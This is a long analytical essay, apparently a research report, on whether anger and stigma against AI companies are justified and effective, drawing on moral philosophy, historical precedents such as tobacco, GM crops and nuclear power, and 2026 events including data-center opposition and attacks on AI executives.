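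As a justification, the defense needs more than the claim that others would build AI. If the replacement would be just as dangerous, a company that joins in has made nothing better. It has to be more careful than its rivals, and its carefulness has to outweigh any speeding up it causes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody builds dangerously powerful AI within a decade, and a 14% chance of disaster if they do. The overall risk is 9.8%. A careful company then joins the race. It reduces the chance of disaster to 12%, but the competition raises the chance that somebody builds the AI to 90%. The overall risk is now 10.8%, so the careful company has made the world more dangerous. (These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would vindicate the company.)

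Coxon thinks this is roughly what happened. In a later discussion on X, reported in 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), he said that Anthropic had largely started the latest race, to build AI that improves itself, because it believed that race was inevitable. He said the pressure had forced OpenAI to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora. He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe negotiations could succeed.

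Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company at the frontier does safety research on the strongest models, sets an example that competitors copy, and can get governments to listen. Those are real advantages, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they outweigh the extra speed. The justification may be true of Anthropic, but it can't be true of every company that uses it, because they can't all be more careful than the others.

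Coxon rejects the whole approach. He said that one should not take part in the race even if it is inevitable. Glover discussed a similar principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover worried that people who live by this care more about their own virtue than about what happens to everyone else. That worry is fair if staying out would leave worse people in charge. But British slave traders argued that the French would take over their business if Parliament banned it, and other countries did carry on the trade for decades after the ban in 1807. Hardly anyone now thinks this would have made it right for Britain to continue.

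The defense is much weaker as an excuse. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has an excuse because he had no reasonable alternative. The founders of AI companies chose to enter the race, and they could leave it and still be rich. Employees have less power, but Coxon showed that they can leave too. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, so he could presumably afford to.

The most plausible claim is the modest one that a company that joins a dangerous race because it sincerely hopes to make it safer deserves less blame than one that joins only for the money, even if both are wrong to join. Anthropic has some right to say this about itself, since it has accepted limits on what it does and asked for laws that would bind it. Someone who is equally furious with every AI company ignores this difference, which ought to matter to her.

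### Whether anger is the right response

Even people who accept all this sometimes say that anger is unhelpful. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that this often misses the point. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where James Baldwin described what white Americans had done to Black Americans and the conservative William F. Buckley replied by asking what good it did to dwell on it. Srinivasan compares such replies to that of an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". He may be right about the effect, but he has changed the subject from whether he deserves the anger to whether it will help.

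Srinivasan calls anger *apt* when it is fitting. For anger to be apt, a person must be angry about a real moral violation, know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. A lifelong fury over a white lie about dinner isn't apt because it is out of proportion. Srinivasan thinks someone who gets angry because of a reasonable mistake has an excuse, but that the anger still isn't apt.

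Some critics of AI may not meet the condition that people be angry because of the wrong. A person who has always loathed AI art, and who quotes Hubinger's 10% only to attack the companies, is not aptly angry about the risk of extinction on this account. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, thinks the condition is too strict and that anger can be apt even when a person's reason for it differs from the fact that justifies it. Either way, the wrong has to be real. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, points out that Srinivasan's account needs an independent theory of morality to determine what counts as a wrong. The work of Hansson and Oberdiek can fill that gap for AI.

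Srinivasan says that giving up apt anger may sometimes be worth it, but that it is a sacrifice, because anger is a way of appreciating an injustice as well as knowing about it. Anyone who tells angry people to calm down therefore has to explain why the consequences matter more. That is easier to explain for AI than for most of her examples. If the fear of extinction is correct, anger that made a catastrophe even slightly more likely would be very harmful, including to the people who are angry.

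Martha Nussbaum is more hostile to anger. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) she argues that it nearly always includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. In her view, people who want this either imagine the suffering will undo the damage, which is magical thinking, or want to lower the wrongdoer's status, which is a poor thing to care about. She makes an exception for *Transition-Anger*, her term for when a person thinks "how outrageous, something must be done" and turns to preventing the next wrong. Srinivasan replies that people who are angry with a friend often want her to recognize what she did, and that this isn't a desire for revenge.

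Nussbaum's criticism applies to a protester who wants Altman ruined and humiliated, but not to one who wants Congress to require licenses for powerful models. Ruining Altman wouldn't make anyone safer. The protester who wants licenses may be just as angry, but she might accept his support.

Myisha Cherry defends anger more warmly. In *The Case for Rage* (2021), she separates several kinds of anger at racism and argues for one that she calls *Lordean rage*, after the writer Audre Lorde. People who feel it direct it at those who take part in the injustice, want change rather than destruction, and care about other victims. One kind she contrasts it with is *narcissistic rage*, which people feel only because the injustice has affected them. In *Political Anger* (2022), she adds that advising people to give up or moderate their anger can itself burden them unfairly.

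Cherry was writing about racism, and few people who worry about AI have suffered anything comparable, but her distinction still helps. An illustrator who wants protection for translators and call-center workers too has a better kind of anger than one who would be content if the companies left only illustrators alone. Srinivasan makes a related point in a recent interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026). She and Law discuss people who have real grievances but direct their anger at the wrong targets, and she argues that political movements can help redirect it. An accountant at OpenAI would be a wrong target for anger at AI companies.

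### When technical objections get nowhere

Another argument for the anger is that moral language may be the only means ordinary people have to challenge AI companies. A company can test its unreleased models, decide which results to publish and hire experts to explain them. A member of the public can't check any of this. Without access to the models, she can't show that the risk is 10% rather than 1%, but she can still object that nobody asked her whether she accepts it.

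The residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls built around a chemical dump, tried technical objections first. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a mother whose son was ill, surveyed her neighbors and found that illnesses seemed to follow the paths of old streams. State officials dismissed her results as housewives' data. In May 1980 angry residents held two federal officials in a house for several hours, and two days later President Carter declared an emergency that let hundreds more families leave. A study of the residents' chromosomes had set off the anger that week, but it had no proper control group. The residents were right that officials had neglected them, but their anger gave a weak study more influence than it deserved.

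The same can happen with AI. People who feel ignored have a good reason to speak in moral terms, but that doesn't make their factual claims more accurate. Some people who use moral language about AI also have power. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

### The Pope's encyclical

Moral criticism of AI doesn't have to be angry. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* explains that the letter applies the Church's established social principles to AI. These include human dignity, the common good, solidarity, and *subsidiarity*, the principle that larger institutions should not take over decisions that smaller communities can make for themselves. The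 letter also covers work, truth and the growing culture of power.

According to a summary reposted in Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*, Leo writes that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. He asks all of them to build for the common good.

Leo's criticism has much in common with the argument from imposed risk, especially in its concern that a few people hold so much power. But outrage needs a target, and Leo holds investors, officials and users responsible as well as the companies. That makes his letter hard to dismiss as hostility to Silicon Valley, but it also makes it easier for any one company to agree with the letter without changing what it does.

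## The view that stigma should be used to slow AI, and what stigma has done elsewhere

An AI company would find it harder to continue as before if investors were embarrassed to own its shares and engineers were embarrassed to say they worked there. In a May 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that this could happen and could slow AI more than the strictest regulation.

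### Miller's prediction

Miller wrote the essay for a contest on when someone would develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. He thought most forecasts focused on the technical problem and assumed that money and researchers would keep coming. He argued that both might stop coming if enough people came to see AI as evil.

He expected unemployment to be one trigger, probably within 5 to 20 years. The first people to lose their jobs might be lawyers, accountants and programmers, who are educated and politically active and would have time to organize. He also expected disgust at sexual uses of AI, such as chatbots that imitate a user's neighbor or former girlfriend, and horror at violent ones, such as drones that a stalker could send after a particular person. Generations of films about murderous machines had already prepared the public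 to think the worst of AI.

The backlash could then cut AI companies off from talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission. If the public came to think of AI researchers as it thinks of arms dealers, Miller wrote, parents would disown them, landlords would turn them away, and researchers with other options would move to jobs in gaming or cybersecurity. Investors who avoid tobacco and gambling might add AI to the list, and a large corporation might sell off an AI business that was hurting its share price. The companies could also lose suppliers, from chipmakers and cloud providers to banks, lawyers and caterers. Miller thinks it is hard to pass a law against something until people condemn it, and that a public that hated AI would also help enforce a ban by reporting offenders.

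The essay took no side on whether a backlash would be good, but in later online comments Miller urged people who fear AI to call the industry's leaders, staff, funders and defenders evil, and to shun them until they are ashamed enough to leave. He would then welcome back anyone who told the public what they had seen inside the industry. He would reserve the stigma for those trying to build superhuman AI and spare the makers of narrower tools.

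Some people who share Miller's fears disagreed with him about using stigma. One argued for calling the work evil but usually not the worker, because people who have been written off have little reason to change their minds. Miller answered that a decade of polite persuasion had failed and that high pay was overriding people's consciences. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that he was one of the people the tactic was supposed to deter, and that it made him less willing to talk to those who used it. He is only one person, and he objected mainly to comparisons with Nazis. Still, the failure of polite persuasion is not evidence that insults would work.

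Miller's prediction that stigma would slow AI also needs different evidence from the recommendation to use it. Stigma might slow AI and still be a bad idea if it slowed careful companies more than careless ones.

### Why readers doubted him

One reader thought AI was too broad a category for people to condemn. The public would blame the particular company that sold sexual chatbots or killer drones, and hundreds of respectable firms that also use AI would condemn it too. The reader also thought too many people would benefit from AI to see it as evil. Events since then partly support Miller, because people who moralize one use of AI tend to moralize the others. But many Americans still use AI regularly, as this reader expected.

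Another pointed to pornography, which has carried a mild stigma for generations and is still a huge business. On this view, only a taboo as strong and universal as the one on incest would stop people from making money from AI. Miller replied that pornography takes only two performers and a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, whereas an advanced AI model takes a lot of money, a skilled team and a great deal of computing power. That is a good reply for companies training the largest models, but it works less well once a company has published a finished model, because others can then run and modify it for far less money.

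A third reader expected at least one government to decide that it needed AGI for national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only serious contender, so it was up to American companies to stop racing. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2023, because Chinese companies now have strong models.

Miller's triggers also don't match the danger he cares about most. Unemployment, deepfakes and drone attacks come from products that people use, while the fear of extinction is about systems that companies have yet to build. A furious public might demand a law against deepfakes, get it, and calm down while companies kept training more powerful models.

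### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Tobacco is the most encouraging precedent for Miller's view. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did in 2022. Stigma contributed to the decline, partly by letting politicians ban smoking in offices and restaurants and raise cigarette taxes without much fear of voters. State governments sued the manufacturers, and in 1998 the largest agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

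However, smokers also had a good private reason to quit, because they had learned that cigarettes could kill them. Taxes also raised the price of cigarettes, and economists usually find that a 10% price rise cuts consumption in rich countries by about 4%. Since stigma made those taxes easier to pass, nobody can neatly separate its effect from theirs.

The industry lost customers but kept finding investors, though it may have had to offer them higher returns. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies than in comparable firms, and that these shares earned higher returns. One would expect this if stigma made the shares cheaper for investors who didn't mind it. Lawsuits are another possible reason, because investors want a higher return from a company that might lose one. Blitz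 and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, attribute the extra returns to ordinary features of the companies, such as high profitability. The economist Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, was the best-performing of the original S&P 500 companies between 1957 and 2003, with a return of nearly 20% a year.

Stigma seems to affect the supply of staff in much the same way. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between two hypothetical jobs writing advertisements at the same salary, one for the American Cancer Society and the other for Camel cigarettes. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch. That is a large sum for a new graduate, but a tobacco company could afford it, and an AI company could afford far more.

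The campaign to divest from fossil fuels set out to use stigma, which makes it the closest model for what Miller proposes. It began on American campuses around 2011, and by 2023 about 1,600 institutions with about $40 trillion in assets had made some kind of commitment to divest. The $40 trillion includes everything those institutions own, most of which was never invested in oil, gas or coal.

*Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) predicted that selling fossil fuel shares would have little direct effect, because other investors would buy them. It predicted a larger effect from stigma, since nearly every earlier divestment campaign it reviewed had led to restrictive laws. Later work supports the prediction about sales. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimated that ethical investors who avoid a company's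 shares raise its cost of capital by too little to affect its investment decisions.

Some evidence suggests that the campaign changed the public debate. *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2017) analyzed about 42,000 news articles and concluded that the radical demand for divestment helped bring milder ideas, such as a carbon tax, into the mainstream. Shell told investors in its 2017 annual report that divestment could hurt its share price and its access to capital, although companies list almost every conceivable risk in those reports. Coal fell from about half of U.S. electricity in 2005 to about a sixth in 2023, mostly because of competition from cheap natural gas. Oil companies faced the same campaign without such a competitor, and they made record profits in 2022.

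### GM crops, nuclear power and cloning

GM crops are close to a natural experiment, because American and European companies had the same technology in the 1990s but faced very different public attitudes. American farmers now grow GM varieties on more than 90% of their corn, cotton and soybean land. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, a type of corn planted mostly in Spain.

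Retailers played an important part in this. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands in about 1999 because shoppers objected, which left farmers with little reason to plant the crops and politicians with little reason to defend them. Similarly, in the United States, Monsanto withdrew a legal, beetle-resistant GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's told its suppliers to stop using it.

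Stigma was not the only cause. Europeans had just lived through the "mad cow" crisis, in which British ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably killed people. European farmers also had less to gain from the crops, and the potato had to compete with a new insecticide. The effects were mostly local. Europe imports millions of tons of GM soybeans to feed its livestock, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. If one region shunned AI, companies could likewise move their work elsewhere.

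Public opposition probably contributed to the decline of nuclear power in the United States, but it was not the only cause. American utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered almost none for three decades. Orders had already nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which many people blame for the decline. Growth in electricity demand had slowed since the oil crisis of 1973, and interest rates and construction costs were rising. Opposition probably added to the costs by leading to stricter rules and longer delays.

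Germany is a better example of what public hostility can do by itself. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the government shut eight of its 17 reactors within months, although nothing had changed at the German plants. It closed the last three in 2023, so campaigners succeeded in ending nuclear power there. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that was the value of lives lost to air pollution, because coal kills more people than nuclear power does.

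Miller cites human cloning as a case in which stigma made bans easy. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning the following month, many countries banned it, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. It must have helped that the condemnation came before anyone had a business to protect.

Yet cloning a person was also dangerous and unprofitable. The scientists made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and few parents want a copy of somebody when they could have a child of their own. The stigma has done much less to prevent cloning that people will pay for, and companies openly clone dogs, cats and horses. Condemnation also failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison for three years.

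In all five cases, stigma had more effect by influencing voters, regulators and customers than by depriving companies of investors or staff. It also had the most effect where the technology already faced other problems, such as high costs or weak demand. Demand for AI in 2026 is enormous, so its opponents probably have their best chance of slowing it by persuading governments to withhold legal permission.

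### Investors, suppliers and customers in 2026

Investors show little sign of being ashamed of AI. On November 19, only two months after Jacob Coxon publicly warned about Anthropic, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The shares fell below the offering price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to *Fortune*.

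Stigma was not cutting off funding for AI if Anthropic could hold the largest share offering in history. Nor was it cutting off suppliers, since a company can't sell $81 billion of shares without banks, lawyers and auditors willing to put their names to the sale. But the offering doesn't show what the shares would have sold for if nobody disapproved of AI, and Anthropic's reputation for caution may make it easier for nervous investors to accept.

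Boycotts have had visible but narrow effects. Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. When OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Many of them seem to have switched to a competitor, since Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's American app chart the same weekend. A boycott like this can punish one company for a particular decision and may make others more careful, but it doesn't help someone who wants less AI in the world if customers only move from one AI company to another.

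### Data centers

Opposition to data centers has been far more effective. Data Center Watch, which tracks the political risks of building them, reported in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled, and they were working in 49 states. The projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025 were worth $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

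TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a lower figure for the second quarter, 45 projects worth $68 billion. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in planned investment halted. These totals need careful reading because a delayed project may open a year late, a developer who loses in one county can try the next, and a canceled project is a much bigger loss than a postponed one.

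*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes states and cities that adopted data center moratoriums before anyone had proposed a particular site, so that officials would have time to write rules on land, water and electricity. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, and Cleveland's council approved a temporary pause.

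This closely resembles Miller's fourth channel, but it isn't clear that stigma caused it. TechRadar lists residents' reasons as strain on power and water supplies, noise, air pollution and doubtful promises of economic benefits. People give similar reasons for opposing warehouses and highways. A developer who agreed to pay for new power lines could win over a resident worried about her electricity bill, but not someone who thinks AI is evil. The movement probably includes both kinds of people, and the second kind may drive much of it, but these figures don't distinguish between them.

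The neighbors' motives may not matter for slowing AI, because a company can't run its chips without a building. It matters more whether the delays together cause a shortage of computing power or just move the buildings to places with less opposition, as BASF moved its crop research. Developers are also fighting back in court, and TechRadar reports that they have started to win.

### What employees have done

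Miller expected stigma to drive researchers out of AI. The clearest sign of unease among researchers in 2026 was a July letter to the US government from people who had stayed in the field. *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development.

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave, or stay and complain. The signers of the letter complained, but stigma may have had little to do with it, since people who work on AI every day have their own reasons to fear it. It is difficult to find good figures on whether disapproval has made researchers harder to hire, so Miller's prediction about talent remains largely untested.

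Employees' complaints can change what a company does. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The promise lasted about seven years, until Google dropped it in February 2025. That was a real achievement, though it must have been less than the employees hoped for. They had influence because Google wanted to keep them, and an employee who has already quit in shame no longer has that influence.

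### Threats and attacks

The backlash has already put people in physical danger. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors allege that he was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning" that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses.

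He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Gunfire also hit Altman's home a few days after the firebombing (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, 2026).

Ordinary employees have received threats too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, in *The Wall Street Journal*) describes a man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on April 15 and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. That month, another man allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of Anthropic's staff. *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* (Dunham, 2026) reports that by June, bodyguards were becoming a standard part of executive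 pay packages.

In September, protesters wrecked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials, who don't build AI or profit from it the way the companies do.

Miller opposes violence, and in 2023 he wrote that it nearly always backfires on the cause it is meant to serve. He acknowledged that the challenge would be to create just enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that anyone got hurt. A reader replied that nobody could calibrate anger so finely, and that if an unstable person turned violent, the guilt would belong to that person and not to the writers he had read.

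The attacker is the guilty one, but a campaigner can still foresee that a very large audience will probably include a few people who turn violent. If a message reaches 100 million people and, to use an invented rate, one in ten million acts on it violently, there will be ten attacks. This doesn't prove that calls for stigma caused the attack on Altman's house. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the accused had written about AI's threat to humanity and "our impending extinction". He could have picked up that fear from the AI companies' own warnings. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) partly blame people who promote AI as inevitable, because hearing that nothing can stop it may make others desperate.

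It is unreasonable to ask people who believe that AI could kill everyone to keep quiet because a stranger might react badly. But they can choose whether to also call particular people evil. A warning about extinction works well without that claim, which is the part most likely to suggest a target.

Violence could also damage the campaign against AI. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports experiments in which people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking traffic or vandalism, felt less connected to the protesters and supported their movement less. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports that a group's radical tactics can make a more moderate group in the same movement look better by comparison. So the firebombing may have helped moderate advocates of regulation,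 but only if the public distinguishes them from the man accused of it.

### Who leaves when a job becomes shameful

Stigma may also do a less visible harm by driving out the wrong people. Miller noted in his essay that researchers in fields with a bad name, such as behavior genetics, are self-selected to be unusually disagreeable and not to mind much what others think. He meant that AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would be easier to shame. By the same reasoning, the AI researchers who stayed would be the hardest to shame.

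Suppose an AI company has 100 researchers, and half of them are scrupulous, meaning that they would report a fault or argue for delaying a release even if it hurt their careers. Stigma leads 40% of the scrupulous researchers to quit, but only 5% of the others. That leaves 30 scrupulous researchers and 47.5 others, so the scrupulous share falls from 50% to about 39%. If the two groups voted on opposite sides about releasing a dangerous model, the scrupulous researchers would have tied before the departures and would now lose.

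Miller's supporters can reply that a smaller workforce may still be safer, because a company with fewer people should also build dangerous AI more slowly. If every researcher contributes equally to progress, work that used to take 12 months will take about 15.5, giving governments and outside scientists three and a half more months to prepare.

However, the company itself would also do less safety work before it finished the new model. Suppose the scrupulous researchers do all of this work. Fifty of them would have done 50 person-years of work in 12 months, but 30 would do only about 39 in 15.5 months. If the 20 who left did safety research elsewhere, they would put in about 26 person-years over the same 15.5 months. To make up the difference, they would need to be at least 44% as productive as they were inside the company. That might be difficult without access to its unreleased models,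 though some could do more good by advising a government.

The reply depends even more on the company not filling the empty jobs. If it hired 22.5 new people who didn't care about the stigma, it would be back to full speed, but only 30% of its researchers would be scrupulous, a smaller share than before. Frank's findings about his students suggest that a company can usually fill a shameful job by paying more. Very few people can do the most advanced AI research, so they would be harder to replace than writers of cigarette advertisements, and stigma might slow a company down for a while. But AI companies also hope to automate much of their own research, and the closer they come, the less stigma will slow them down.

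## Whether refusing to weigh benefits shows that a moral view is mistaken

An illustrator might tell a pollster that AI art should be illegal however much good it does. People who think much of the anger at AI is a mistake rely heavily on answers like hers, which can look closed-minded. Those who think the companies have earned the anger can reply that her answer is principled, because some things are wrong whatever anyone gains from them. The researchers who found this refusal to weigh benefits in opinions of AI don't quite agree either. Inzlicht distrusts absolute rules, while Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable.

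### How researchers measure it

The measure comes from *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997), which defines a *protected value* as one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, particularly money. Baron and Spranca proposed that people with such values follow absolute rules about how to act rather than judging the results. If so, these people would think a small violation is as bad as a large one. They would also care about their own part in a wrong even when it makes no difference, for example by refusing to buy shares in a logging company when refusing saves no trees. When asked to make a trade-off, they would get angry or wishfully deny that anyone needs to make one. In five studies, each of these tendencies was associated with refusing trade-offs.

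Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted the questions for a survey of Americans. Participants first said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. They then said whether they agreed with three statements:

- It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
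- It would be wrong "even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong".

The 71% figure is the share of opponents who agreed with the first of these statements and so counted as absolutists. The three statements match the three signs of moral opposition that Inzlicht and Oldemburgo de Mello's team later looked for in attitudes to AI. Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* reports even higher proportions in Europe, where 87% of German opponents and 93% of French ones were absolutists.

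Absolute answers are also common on subjects where few people think the public is irrational. When Scott et al. asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% of participants were absolutely opposed, compared with 46% for genetically modified (GM) food. If an absolute answer were enough to show that a view is mistaken, opposition to this kind of fishing would be mistaken more often than opposition to GM food.

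### Whether people mean it

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) suspected that many people give absolute answers without thinking hard, much as they might agree that all apples are red. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 acts and said whether great enough benefits could ever make each one acceptable. Ninety percent ruled out a company dumping its trash in a river, but only 64% ruled out doctors taking organs from dying patients without consent. Probably few students had thought about both acts and concluded that benefits could justify taking the organs but not dumping the trash.

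In a later experiment with 63 people, the researchers asked some participants to think of benefits that would justify the acts. Among those who did this for only half of the acts, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for that half and hardly changed for the rest. In total, people who had given an absolute answer tried to think of an exception 51 times. They couldn't think of one 18 times, thought of one but kept their answer 16 times, and thought of one and gave up their answer 17 times. So they gave up a third of their absolute answers, which is a lot for such a gentle challenge, but kept most of them.

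In another of the experiments, 49 people imagined they were government officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might, for example, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but might also make a wild plant extinct. Some participants said that a given harm was unacceptable at any probability. In those cases, they still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million. They approved it less than 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten.

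Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The wheat experiment is weaker support for this than it seems, because accepting a tiny risk of a wrong is different from accepting the wrong. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kill a pedestrian for money, yet nearly everyone will drive to work, which slightly raises the chance of killing one. The participants with absolute values were also only half as likely as the others to approve the wheat at the lowest risk. Some protected values look quite firm. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that describing outcomes positively or negatively did not affect people with strong protected values about the environment, but clearly swayed people who had few.

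Scott et al. found a smaller drop in absolute opposition than Baron and Leshner did. In a pilot study with 355 online workers, some participants rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among the global poor, before answering the survey questions. Of these participants, 29% were absolutely opposed, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first. The difference was not significant, and Scott et al. took it as a sign that arguments don't reliably move absolutists. But with so few people, the true drop could have been zero or as large as about 16 percentage points, so the pilot doesn't contradict Baron and Leshner's drop of 14. People may also find it easier to resist an argument that a researcher supplies than an exception they thought of themselves.

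### Harm, disgust and fear

Kurt Gray argues that people judge acts by looking for an agent and a victim, and he denies that opponents of GM food are absolutists. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalyzed the data from Scott et al. Among the supposed absolutists, those who thought GM food was riskier wanted much stricter laws, while those who felt more disgusted by it did not want significantly stricter ones. The link between perceived risk and strictness was somewhat stronger among the supposed absolutists than among other people. Gray and Schein think the supposed absolutists care about harm as much as anyone, and that they agree with the survey statement because they can't imagine GM food doing any good.

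Gray and Schein draw a comparison with child prostitution, which almost everyone would ban no matter how great the benefits, because it harms children. The example supports their view, but it also shows that a person can object to something because of the harm and still be right to ignore the benefits to other people. Their statistics are less decisive, because someone who already hates GM food will readily believe that it is dangerous.

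Scott et al. also found that absolutists were more easily disgusted than other people. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, doubted that the feeling was really disgust. They asked 130 students how "disgusting" they found unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog poop, and, in a separate session, what specific sensations the events caused. Three weeks later, the students said whether three technologies should be banned or restricted regardless of their benefits. Students who rated the events more disgusting were somewhat more absolutist about GM food (a correlation of 0.25). Absolutism had almost no correlation with nausea and gagging, the sensations that define disgust (0.03), but it did correlate with feeling "creeped out" (0.25).

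*People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear* (Inbar and Scott, 2018) defended the original claim, and *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues, 2018) replied that people who think about GM food mostly feel worry and suspicion. The disagreement matters because feeling creeped out is a response to a possible threat. A person who feels that way may be worried about consequences she can't name, and learning how the technology works might reassure her.

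In 2017 Royzman and his colleagues accepted that the students' answers were absolutist and disputed only the emotion behind them. In a later paper, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, they questioned the absolutism itself, arguing that ordinary people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and doubt its value. The students who were absolute about GM food also tended to be absolute about nuclear power and stem cell research. So part of what looks like a moral attitude to AI may be an attitude to new technology in general.

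### Three meanings of "nothing would change my mind"

The illustrator may be stating a considered rule that it is wrong to use people's drawings without asking, however much others enjoy the results. Or she may not believe in the benefits, and hear "however great the benefits" as a sales pitch. Or she may be choosing the strongest answer to show how much she dislikes AI art. She would agree with the survey statement in all three cases, so a researcher would have to ask another question to find out which applies.

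| Follow-up question | She holds a rule | She doubts the benefits | She is expressing dislike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would it be acceptable if a source you trust confirmed the benefits? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Would it be acceptable if every artist had agreed to it? | Yes | Only if the benefits were real | No, and she may find a new objection |
| Can you think of any case in which it would be acceptable? | Perhaps, to prevent a worse wrong of the same kind | Yes, if the benefits were real | Often, once she tries |

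The question about the artists' agreement is the most useful, and Scott et al. asked nothing like it about GM food. They asked people to imagine more good coming from an act, but not to imagine the act without the feature that makes it wrong. Someone with a rule against taking people's work will ignore the amount of good but change her mind at once on learning that the artists agreed. Scott et al. call absolutists "evidence insensitive", but they only measured whether people would ignore risks and benefits.

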